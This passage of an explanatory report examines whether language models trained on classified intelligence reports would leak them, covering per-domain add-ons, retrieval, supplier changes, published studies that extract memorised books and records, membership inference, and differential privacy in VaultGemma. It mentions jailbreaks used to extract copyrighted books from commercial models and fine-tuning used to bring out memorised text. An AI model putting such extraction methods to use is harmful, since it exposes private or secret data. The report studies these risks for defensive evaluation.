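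Non-interference also protects only the answers, so someone who steals the file with all the add-ons has everything that training stored in them. The system must also receive the right access policy for each user, and a mistake in the ordinary software that manages permissions would defeat the guarantee. A user who is allowed to see both X and Y can still combine them into something more sensitive than either, which is the compilation problem again.

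Even so, the design makes it much easier to label weights by source. The add-on for X takes the label of X's reports, and only a file that bundles several add-ons needs the highest label among them. The agency can also withdraw one programme by deleting its add-on, which it could not do with weights trained on everything together.

### Separate models and retrieval

The Pentagon could train one model for each classification level. It would need only a few, and people with Secret clearances would not use the Top Secret one. But everybody at the same level would share a model, so this would not help the analysts on X and Y. Training a model for every combination of permissions would solve that problem but is infeasible, because ten programmes have 1,024 combinations and the 50 Reddit domains have more than a quadrillion. Training one full model per domain keeps the number manageable, but a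 user with access to several domains must then choose one model at a time. Tiwari and colleagues found that such users usually did better when the system combined experts.

| Design | Protects need-to-know? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | Only if every user may see all the data | Almost nobody qualifies |
| One model per classification level | No | Colleagues at the same level can see each other's secrets |
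| One model per combination of permissions | Yes | Far too many models |
| One add-on per domain | Yes, if staff sort the data correctly | More hardware, and little testing on large models |
| Retrieval | Yes, document by document | The model learns nothing lasting from the documents |

Retrieval protects need-to-know with tools that security staff already understand. Tiwari and colleagues accept this but regard retrieval and training as complementary. Each retrieved document makes the input longer and the answer more expensive, which limits how much the model can use at once. They expect training to work better for learning a writing style, absorbing specialist terms or merging knowledge from a large collection. They also cite 2023 research that found irrelevant text in the input easily distracted models.

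This part of their case has weakened, since current models can handle far longer inputs and copy a house style from a few examples. Their argument about images is stronger. A program that recognises submarines in sonar or satellite pictures must be trained on many examples, and there is no obvious way to replace that training by pasting a few pictures into the input. Retrieval looks like the better choice for the agency's summariser, because the analyst already has the report she wants summarised, and one or two approved samples would show the model the agency's style.

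Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect training. It would not replace access control either, because it restricts what every user can gain from the protected data, including users who are entitled to all of it.

### Who keeps the weights when the supplier changes

Training also makes it harder to change suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026. Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few language models approved for the department's classified networks. It reached them through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which, Fortune reported, ran the platforms that hosted it. Anthropic then refused to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products.

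A federal court in California ruled in August that these measures were unlawful. In September, an appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenge under the Supply Chain Security Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department began moving its classified AI work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the work had moved, with the rest due to move by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

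According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. Both sides agreed that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in a national security system. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used them, and a monitoring tool that scored the risk of users' prompts did not send the scores back to the company. Anthropic's chief executive repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted a different supplier.

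No known public source indicates that Claude Gov was trained on classified data, and The Decoder's account suggests that no model had been by March. The department could therefore stop using the models without leaving secrets in a former supplier's weights. It would still have had to handle conversation logs and search indexes, but it already knew how to classify and store those.

Under the March plan, a similar dispute would be harder to settle. The tuned weights would combine the company's most valuable product with the government's secrets. The company could not take its copy back, because the copy might contain classified information. The government might have no right to keep running it, because owning the training data does not by itself make it the owner of the model. The public accounts of the plan do not address this problem.

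Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts how the armed services previously lacked rights to technical data for aircraft such as the C-17 and the F-22, which limited their maintenance choices. In August 2025 the department published a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes. Trope explains that the department wants licences to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems, without the original developer if necessary. A licence for tuned weights would need to let the department run the model after the contract ended, at least until a replacement was ready.

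The department could not simply move what a model had learned to its successor. An add-on trained for one company's model will not work in another's, because its numbers work only with the weights it was trained alongside. Michael wants several suppliers because the leading model changes often. With three suppliers and 50 domains, the department would need 150 add-ons, and 50 new ones whenever a supplier replaced its model. If the department used a collection of documents for retrieval instead, changing models would require at most a new search index.

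Someone must also decide what happens to the old weights. Investigators might need them to find out why a model gave certain advice, but the department would have to guard every stored copy, and the former supplier will want proof that nobody still uses its product. Keeping the tuning in separate add-ons would help, since the department could delete the company's model and keep its own add-ons in a classified archive. If training had changed the company's weights throughout, the department would have to keep or destroy the whole file. A contract should settle that choice before training starts, while the company can still take its model back.

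## How much training text has been recovered from language models

No known public study has tried to recover text from a model trained on classified reports. Anyone judging what text the agency's summariser might reveal has to rely on experiments with other material, mostly published books and, in a few cases, emails and hospital records. These experiments have recovered anything from almost no text to a whole novel.

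The early recoveries were short. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, with only query access, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. The longest verbatim string they recovered was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

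### What counts as a recovery

A good language model sometimes produces a phrase from its training data just because the phrase is predictable, so researchers count only long matches. In the usual test, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and check whether it continues with exactly the remaining 50, about 37 words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens as the field's minimum for a claim of extraction.

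In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the length of the target text matters. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights and public training data, and compared Wikipedia passages it was trained on with similar passages from after its training. With 10-token targets, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, which it could not have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recoveries were not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

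The 50-token rule suits researchers, who mainly want to avoid false claims. Security testers are more concerned about missing a leak, and an informant's name is only a few tokens long. A tester who applied the rule to the agency's summariser would ignore an answer that named him. A better test for short secrets is whether the model gives the real name a much higher probability than similar names that were not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues similarly compare training passages with passages outside the training data to separate memorised text from predictable text.

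Newer studies also replace the yes-or-no result with the chance that the model produces the whole second half of the passage. This is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

Even if a model gave every token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance, it would produce the whole passage correctly only about once in 200 tries. A tester needs both the weights and the passage to calculate this probability directly, without waiting for the passage to appear. An owner can therefore check a model far more thoroughly than a thief who does not know what to look for.

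### Books in models with public weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing it exactly for 50 tokens, and moved through each book ten characters at a time to avoid missing memorised stretches.

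Most models tested had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

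They also checked their method for false positives. It found only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published after the Llama models were trained. In Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, it found famous passages such as verses from the King James Bible, which the model had probably seen elsewhere.

Popularity partly explains why models memorise more of some books than others, because people copy passages from popular books across the internet and those passages then appear many times in the training data. Seven large models from several companies had memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. However, Cooper and colleagues say that researchers do not fully understand why a model memorises some texts and not others.

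The differences between models are just as large. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages that together cover 43% of the Harry Potter book, each with a probability of at least 50%. The figure was 4.4% for Llama 1 65B, an older model of similar size, and 0.08% for the smaller Pythia 12B, although all three were trained on Books3. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices, such as whether to remove duplicates from the training data, also affect memorisation, but companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the causes.

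The amount of text recovered also depends on the length of the excerpt used as a prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens and nearly 80% when given 800. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect how little context the testers supplied. The agency's own staff have the full reports, so they can test the model with longer excerpts.

Exact matching also misses leaks, since a Secret sentence with one word changed would normally still be Secret. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differed from the original by a few tokens. For OLMo 2 32B, this raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no chance of appearing word for word had more than an 85% chance of appearing in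 nearly the same words.

### Memorised text that is out of reach

The weights can also hold text that prompting is unlikely to recover. In their 2026 study of first principles, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage of the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage of the newer one. By that measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% allowing for small differences.

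If a model has probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance that it produces the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻²¹, which was enough to count as memorised for some books, a 95% chance would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

Labelling by recovery depends on what it means for weights to contain a report. Under a strict reading, the agency's weights would contain a report if its text had left any detectable trace, while under a practical reading they would contain it only if somebody could obtain the text with realistic effort. Cooper and colleagues recommend the practical reading for the word "extractable", and it seems the better basis for a security label too. But what counts as realistic effort depends on the method. Their near-verbatim search finds some low-probability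 passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts, so a passage that seems to need thousands of attempts may take far less work to obtain.

### Books in commercial models

Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders have only query access and the companies train them to refuse some requests. In August and September 2025 Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four such models. They supplied only a short opening from each book, and they counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched the original and came in the right order. For two of the models they first needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

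| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Each figure comes from the most successful run on that model, and settings differed between models, so the figures do not rank the models by risk. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the results do not show how much text could be recovered from them. A control test on a novel published after the models were trained recovered nothing.

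A small percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. If an agency's model reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 reports of 1,000 words each, it would release 130,000 words.

GPT-4.1's low score is weak evidence about what its weights hold, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers tried again chapter by chapter, they recovered text from other parts of some books. Refusals give some protection when users can only query the model, but much less if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can train the model further.

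*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that this kind of further training brings out books that a model memorised earlier. It reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper argues that this figure is unsound because it adds up matches as short as five words, and because the questions contained detailed summaries that could have supplied some of those words. In 24 of 243 tests, the method counted 20–51% of a book as reproduced even though no single answer contained more than 20 consecutive words from the passage being tested.

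Cooper's criticism of the percentage is convincing, but Cooper accepts that the longest matches are genuine, including one of about 460 words, and that fine-tuning can reveal text from earlier training. An agency that finds no memorised text in its summariser should therefore test it again after another office trains it further. Cooper also co-wrote the other four studies of memorised books and Wikipedia text described here, so much of this evidence, and the standard for judging it, comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

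### Models fine-tuned on private records

The closest published match to the agency's summariser is a medical one. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. In between 2% and 30% of tests, the models reproduced 30 consecutive tokens from those records. They also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the legal term for details such as names and dates that could identify a patient. The researchers manually reviewed 200 outputs and found potentially sensitive information in 98, including diagnoses and family relationships that the legal definition doesn't cover.

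Some of those matches may not be secrets. Thirty tokens is shorter than the usual minimum, hospital notes repeat stock phrases, and a model can guess a common name or date. But Li and colleagues have stronger evidence from a different set of hospital records, MIMIC-III. A model trained on those records reproduced 30-token runs in 15.3% of tests, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, a general model used as the baseline. Predictable hospital language cannot easily explain a gap that wide.

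They also found that up to 87% of the text memorised in one round of medical training remained after a further round on new tasks. The agency should not expect later training on harmless material to erase the earlier reports by itself.

Repetition has the clearest effect on how much text can be recovered. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then tried to recover them using only query access and the text immediately before each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, two of the four models reproduced at least half of the details that appeared 10 times, and a third model reproduced at least half of those that appeared 50 times. The fourth model, which Google had originally trained with differential privacy, reproduced less than half at every repetition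 count tested.

This is mildly reassuring for an informant named in one report, but much less so for one named in ten. Noor and colleagues trained their models on the data three times, so a detail that appeared 10 times influenced training 30 times. Their models were also small, with only one or two billion weights. An outsider would rarely know the words before a name in a secret report, but a cleared colleague on a neighbouring programme might.

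The amount of text a model memorises also depends on the type of text. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained models once on a million short sequences from each of six sources and tested for exact 50-token matches. They excluded text that the original model could already reproduce. A model with 1.4 billion weights memorised 0.015% of the general web text but 4.6% of the emails from the energy company Enron, about 300 times as much. They attribute much of the memorisation in emails and conversations to duplicated and templated text.

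Intelligence reports probably resemble the emails more than the web text, since they reuse headings and often quote earlier reports. Removing exact duplicates would help, but the same fact may appear in many reports in different words.

Borkar and colleagues also measured the effect of size, using versions of one model with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights. Memorisation grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the text, so a model ten times larger memorises about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences. The agency would probably want a large model for its accuracy, but that model would also memorise more of its training text.

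One partial remedy is a program that predicts, before fine-tuning begins, which sequences a model will memorise. An agency could then inspect or remove those passages first. For general web text, the 1% of sequences the program rated riskiest included more than 90% of those that models later memorised. It did much worse on chatbot conversations, where the 20% rated riskiest included 56% of the memorised sequences.

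*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small set of pathology reports reduced the amount of personal data that models revealed, apparently because each detail appeared too few times for them to learn it. But fine-tuning on hospital discharge summaries increased their memorisation of names.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA, which trains small add-ons to a model, was highly resistant to extraction. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA and still recovered repeated contact details. One likely reason for the difference is that their attacker knew the text before each secret, while the attacker in the other study had no training text to start from. LoRA may well reduce leaks, but the agency could not rely on it against somebody who knows part of a report.

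The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues more generally that people overrate the danger of models reciting text from their first round of training, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. It points out that developers use enormous, varied collections and go through them only a few times. That is a fair point about the public web, but fine-tuning collections are small and uniform, and the developer may go through them repeatedly. For example, *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) used up to eight passes over at most 5,000 samples to represent typical private fine-tuning data, so even a name that appeared once could influence training eight times.

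### How much the weights could hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the most that a model can store. Because a model can predict much of ordinary text from general patterns without storing it, they trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn.

Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Recording one therefore takes 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the string probability p, somebody who has the model can record it in only −log₂ p bits. The saving is the amount the model has stored:

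stored bits = 704 + log₂ p

The result is zero if the model has stored nothing about the string (p = 2⁻⁷⁰⁴) and 704 if it has stored the whole string (p = 1). Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over all the strings and repeated the experiment with increasingly large collections. The total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Applied to a model with eight billion weights, the estimate gives:

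- total capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes
- spread over 15 trillion tokens, the training data of one recent model of this size: about 0.002 bits per token
- spread over 10 million tokens, roughly the size of the agency's ten thousand reports: 2,880 bits per token

A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits to record. The model could therefore store at most a small fraction of its web data, but it has about 170 times the capacity needed to store a complete copy of the reports.

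The figure of 2,880 bits is an upper limit, not an estimate of what fine-tuning will store. The weights of the agency's model are already full of grammar, facts and older text before fine-tuning begins. Most of each report is predictable, so it contains little to store, and fine-tuning normally stops after a few passes. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models for a million steps on strings that the models could learn only by memorising them.

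The capacity estimate is uncertain. It comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a model with eight billion means extrapolating 400-fold. Morris and colleagues call their measurement a lower bound because better training might store more. But a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per weight. Even at that rate, the eight-billion-weight model would have 640 bits of capacity for every token in the reports.

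Small add-ons can store less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts their capacity at about 2 bits per weight or more. At that rate, an add-on of 14 million weights, the size Tiwari and colleagues used for each security domain, could hold about 3.5 megabytes. That is probably too little for all 60 megabytes of the agency's reports, but plenty for every informant's name.

A model with a low average rate of memorisation may still have memorised a small secret collection. If a developer mixed the agency's 10 million tokens into 15 trillion tokens of web text, they would make up less than one ten-thousandth of one percent of the total. The model could memorise every word with almost no effect on its average rate, and a tester who sampled the training data at random would almost never pick a secret passage. Llama 3.1 70B's average of 0.6% similarly obscured its memorisation of *1984*.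 Tests before release therefore need to target the protected documents themselves.

Even a clean result from a targeted test does not prove that the data is absent, because someone can tamper with the training code so that it hides data in the weights.

### Confirming that a record was used

Membership inference works poorly on the text from a large model's first round of training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest known methods to models with up to a billion weights. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the method scores a record from the training data higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

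Morris and colleagues attribute the weakness to the amount of training data. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on datasets of different sizes and tested a simple form of membership inference, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 0.96 with 19 million training examples but only 0.55 with 171 million. Modern models have far more training text per weight than that, so they predict that the simple method would do no better than chance on an average record.

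The agency cannot rely on that prediction, because its fine-tuning set is tiny compared with its model. In some of the researchers' tests on small collections, membership inference scored 0.97 even though they could not extract a single passage. A model can therefore reveal which documents it was trained on without reproducing any of their text.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.77 on Llama 3.1 70B with a set of clinical notes called Asclepius. When wrongly flagging only 1% of records outside the training data, the paper's own method found 6.6% of the training records and an older method found 12.2%.

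Even rates that low could be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Suppose the service has a leaked document that is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and that would have been in the training data if genuine. If the older method flagged the document, the chance that it was genuine would rise from 50% to about 92%. But the method would flag only about one genuine document in eight, and an unflagged document would remain almost as doubtful as before.

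Confirming that a document was in the training data can be damaging even when the outsider already knows every word of it, because the secret may be how the agency collects intelligence. For example, a foreign ministry might suspect that the agency is reading its telegrams. If it could show that one of them was in the training data, it would learn that the agency had obtained it, and it could change its codes or look for the source.

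## VaultGemma and the guarantee of differential privacy

A test for memorised text covers only the methods the testers tried. With differential privacy, a developer adds random noise during training and can then prove a limit on what anyone could learn about a single record from the finished model. The limit applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet, and it holds whether someone has the weights or can only query the model. If the agency could prove a tight enough limit for its summariser, it would have a case for moving the weights that did not depend on its testers' skill.

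The best public example is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google released in September 2025. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training it with differential privacy from the start, on the 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text Google had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2.

### The definition

Let A be a training procedure that involves some chance, and let D and D′ be two training collections that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair and every set S of models that it could produce:

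Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any outcome of interest. For the agency, it might be the set of models that name the informant when a user asks about a certain port. Suppose training without his report would produce such a model by chance one time in a million. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training with his report could produce one at most 7.4 times in a million, plus δ. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit, and if ε and δ were both zero, the report would make no difference.

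The δ term is an allowance for failure. A procedure that published each record outright with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would still meet the definition, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. VaultGemma has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its training text divides into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the definition alone would permit a procedure that published one or two of them on average, though VaultGemma's noise does not fail in that all-or-nothing way. For the agency's ten thousand reports, the same δ would mean about one chance in a million that any report was published, which is small enough to ignore in what follows.

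### Clipping, noise and a running total

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, explain the standard method of private training. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and works out, for each one, how every weight should change to reduce the loss on it. This list of changes is the example's gradient, and an odd example, such as a report with a rare name in it, can have a very large one. The program shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C until its length is C, which researchers call clipping. It then adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to the entry for every weight, and divides by the batch size B:

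update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The noise has standard deviation σC, and the developer chooses σ.

For VaultGemma, σ was 0.61 and an average batch held about 518,000 sequences. This noise alone would not hide a sequence from an observer who knew it was in the batch, because the sequence's gradient can be longer than the typical noise in the same direction. The rest of the protection comes from selecting sequences at random. Each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch, so it was used about four times in 100,000 steps, and an observer cannot tell in which steps.

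The noise can leave a pattern visible when many sequences share it. By the same numbers, if one sequence in 10,000 contains a pattern, an average batch includes about 52 such sequences. If all 52 push the weights the same way, their combined push can be 85 times the typical noise in that direction, and the model will learn the pattern.

Each step reveals a little about the examples in it, so another program keeps a running total over all the steps and reports it as ε and δ. The total grows more slowly than it would by simple addition, because random losses partly cancel, but it never shrinks. If the agency retrained its summariser every month on the same reports and released each version, it would have to include every run in the total.

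The total is correct only if the calculation matches the way the program picks its batches. Ertan and van Dijk say that most developers shuffle the data and divide it into fixed batches, then report an ε calculated for independent random selection, which can make the protection look stronger than it is. Sinha and colleagues did select sequences independently, then padded or trimmed the batches to a fixed size. The guarantee can also leave out the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. VaultGemma's was trained without differential privacy, which hardly matters for public text, but a tokenizer built from secret reports could list a codename as a single token.

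A security officer who receives a claimed ε will therefore need someone to check the code. NIST, the US standards agency, has noted that such claims are hard to compare because standards are lacking. Its guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), describes common pitfalls in implementing the mathematics in software.

Clipping without noise is less demanding but gives no differential privacy guarantee. In the experiment with repeated email addresses and phone numbers, Noor and colleagues found that clipping delayed leaks in some models. But with clipping, Llama 3.2 1B still reproduced every detail that appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 1B reproduced 83% of them, compared with 62% without clipping. When they added noise, at ε = 5, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts.

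### VaultGemma's memorisation and accuracy

Sinha and colleagues ran the usual 50-token test on VaultGemma with about a million passages from its training data. They found no exact matches and no near matches within a 10% difference. The same test detected some memorisation in every Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy. The proof also covers names too short for this test, if they appear in just one sequence.

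The cost is accuracy. Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, from 2019. These are the scores on five of the seven benchmarks:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likely end of a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Everyday physical problems (PIQA) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
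| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests and 50% on the next two, so some of these gaps are larger than they look. The widest gap is in trivia, where a model needs facts that may occur in only a few documents. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), rates the model about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The model also accepts only 1,024 tokens of input and, according to Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, has not been trained to follow instructions.

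As of early December 2026, no openly released model larger than VaultGemma is known to have been trained with differential privacy from the start. Two studies from that autumn still used VaultGemma as their example of such a model. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, the program found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Where VaultGemma had failed to learn facts, it filled the gaps with false ones rather than simply leaving them out.

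The agency would not need a model like VaultGemma, however, because its secrets are all in the fine-tuning data. It could take a strong public model and fine-tune that privately. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning leaves data from the first round of training exposed, but the agency's first round used only public text. Fine-tuning VaultGemma without privacy would not protect the secrets. Noor and colleagues did this and recovered 46% of the details that appeared 50 times.

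Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. Noor and colleagues tested their models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which guessing scores about 33%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, private fine-tuning at ε = 5 reduced the score from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B. VaultGemma, the only model with differential privacy in both pretraining and fine-tuning, fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing.

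Ramesh and colleagues found smaller losses with GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, but the gains from fine-tuning were small to begin with. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products created after its initial training ended. On those products, 32.9% of its claims were supported before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model had apparently learned nothing about the new products at the stricter setting. All of these models are small, and larger ones may lose less.

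Better methods will not entirely remove the loss in performance, because privacy requires a minimum amount of noise. Ertan and van Dijk proved that when training makes one pass through the data in M steps, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to stop a strong enough attacker from doing much better than chance at guessing whether a record was used. For VaultGemma, which made roughly one pass in 24,500 steps, the minimum is about 0.22. Below that, the attacker could guess correctly at least 73% of the time. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is well above it. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update. Someone who steals the finished weights sees only the end result, so the real risk is probably lower than the theory allows.

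### The limit at ε = 2

Suppose that the foreign ministry in the earlier example thinks it 50% likely that the agency trained its model on a certain telegram. The ministry obtains the weights and studies them. If p is the probability it started with and p′ the probability it ends with, the definition gives:

p′ ≤ e^ε p / (e^ε p + 1 − p)

At ε = 2 and p = 0.5, this is 3.69 / (3.69 + 0.5), or about 88%. If the ministry started at 1%, its confidence could rise to about 7%. The limit also applies to decreases. If the ministry started at 50%, its confidence could not fall below about 12%, so it could never be sure that the agency had missed the telegram.

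Officials have to decide whether 88% is acceptable. The ministry might change its codes at that level, or might already have done so at 50%. At ε = 0.1 the ministry could reach at most 52.5%, but that would require far more noise.

The 88% limit applies to guessing whether a record was used in training. An outsider may instead know that a report exists and want to know which of two suspects it names. VaultGemma's privacy accounting compares training with a record to training with that record blanked out, so replacing one name with the other counts as two changes, first to a blank and then to the other name. This doubles ε to 4 and raises the limit from 88% to about 98%, which would give the informant little protection.

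The informant is safer if the outsider has no shortlist. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) derives limits on many kinds of attack from only the privacy parameters and the attacker's chance of success without the model. If a foreign service had one chance in 10,000 of guessing the informant's name, a model with ε = 2 could raise that to at most about 7 in 10,000.

These figures are upper bounds, and measured leaks are often much lower. At ε = 8, the formula allows an outsider's confidence that a record was in the training data to rise from 50% to 99.97%, but Noor and colleagues found that membership inference did no better than chance at ε = 3, 5 and 8. An agency that relies on those measurements at ε = 8, however, is again labelling the model by what can be recovered from it, with noise as an extra precaution.

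### When a secret appears more than once

The guarantee weakens quickly as a secret spreads. If k records contain it, the protection for all of them together is kε. The table shows the highest probability that an observer could reach when the guarantee for each record is ε = 2:

| Records containing the secret | Combined ε | Starting at 1% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | 88% |
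| 2 | 4 | 36% | 98% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% |
| 10 | 20 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

At ten records, e^ε is about 485 million and the limit says almost nothing.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Sinha and colleagues cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a report of about 1,000 tokens would usually be split across two sequences. They included some documents as many as seven times and counted each copy as a separate record, so the combined ε for a passage that appeared seven times is 14.

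Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain information about it, the model can generally supply it. This is sensible for public text, because facts that many people have written down are seldom private.

A classified fact, by contrast, may appear in many documents. A sensor's range may be Secret and still appear in thousands of test results, maintenance logs, training manuals and mission plans. Some may reveal it only indirectly, through the distance they prescribe between ships. In training, the range is therefore a general pattern, like the usual layout of a report. Differentially private training at ε = 2 would protect each document, but the resulting model could still answer a question about the range correctly.

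A small collection with a lot of noise can have the opposite result. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated some facts more often than others. At ε = 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 and below, it did not learn even those. Noor and colleagues likewise recovered none of the details that appeared 50 times when they trained at ε = 5, even though the formal guarantee for 50 records is an ε of 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

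Strong noise, then, may well keep a widely repeated secret out of the agency's summariser. But the method cannot distinguish a common secret from a common abbreviation, so it would also keep the model from learning most other things that occur as often as the secret. This is a problem because the agency wants the model to learn the terms and habits that recur across its reports.

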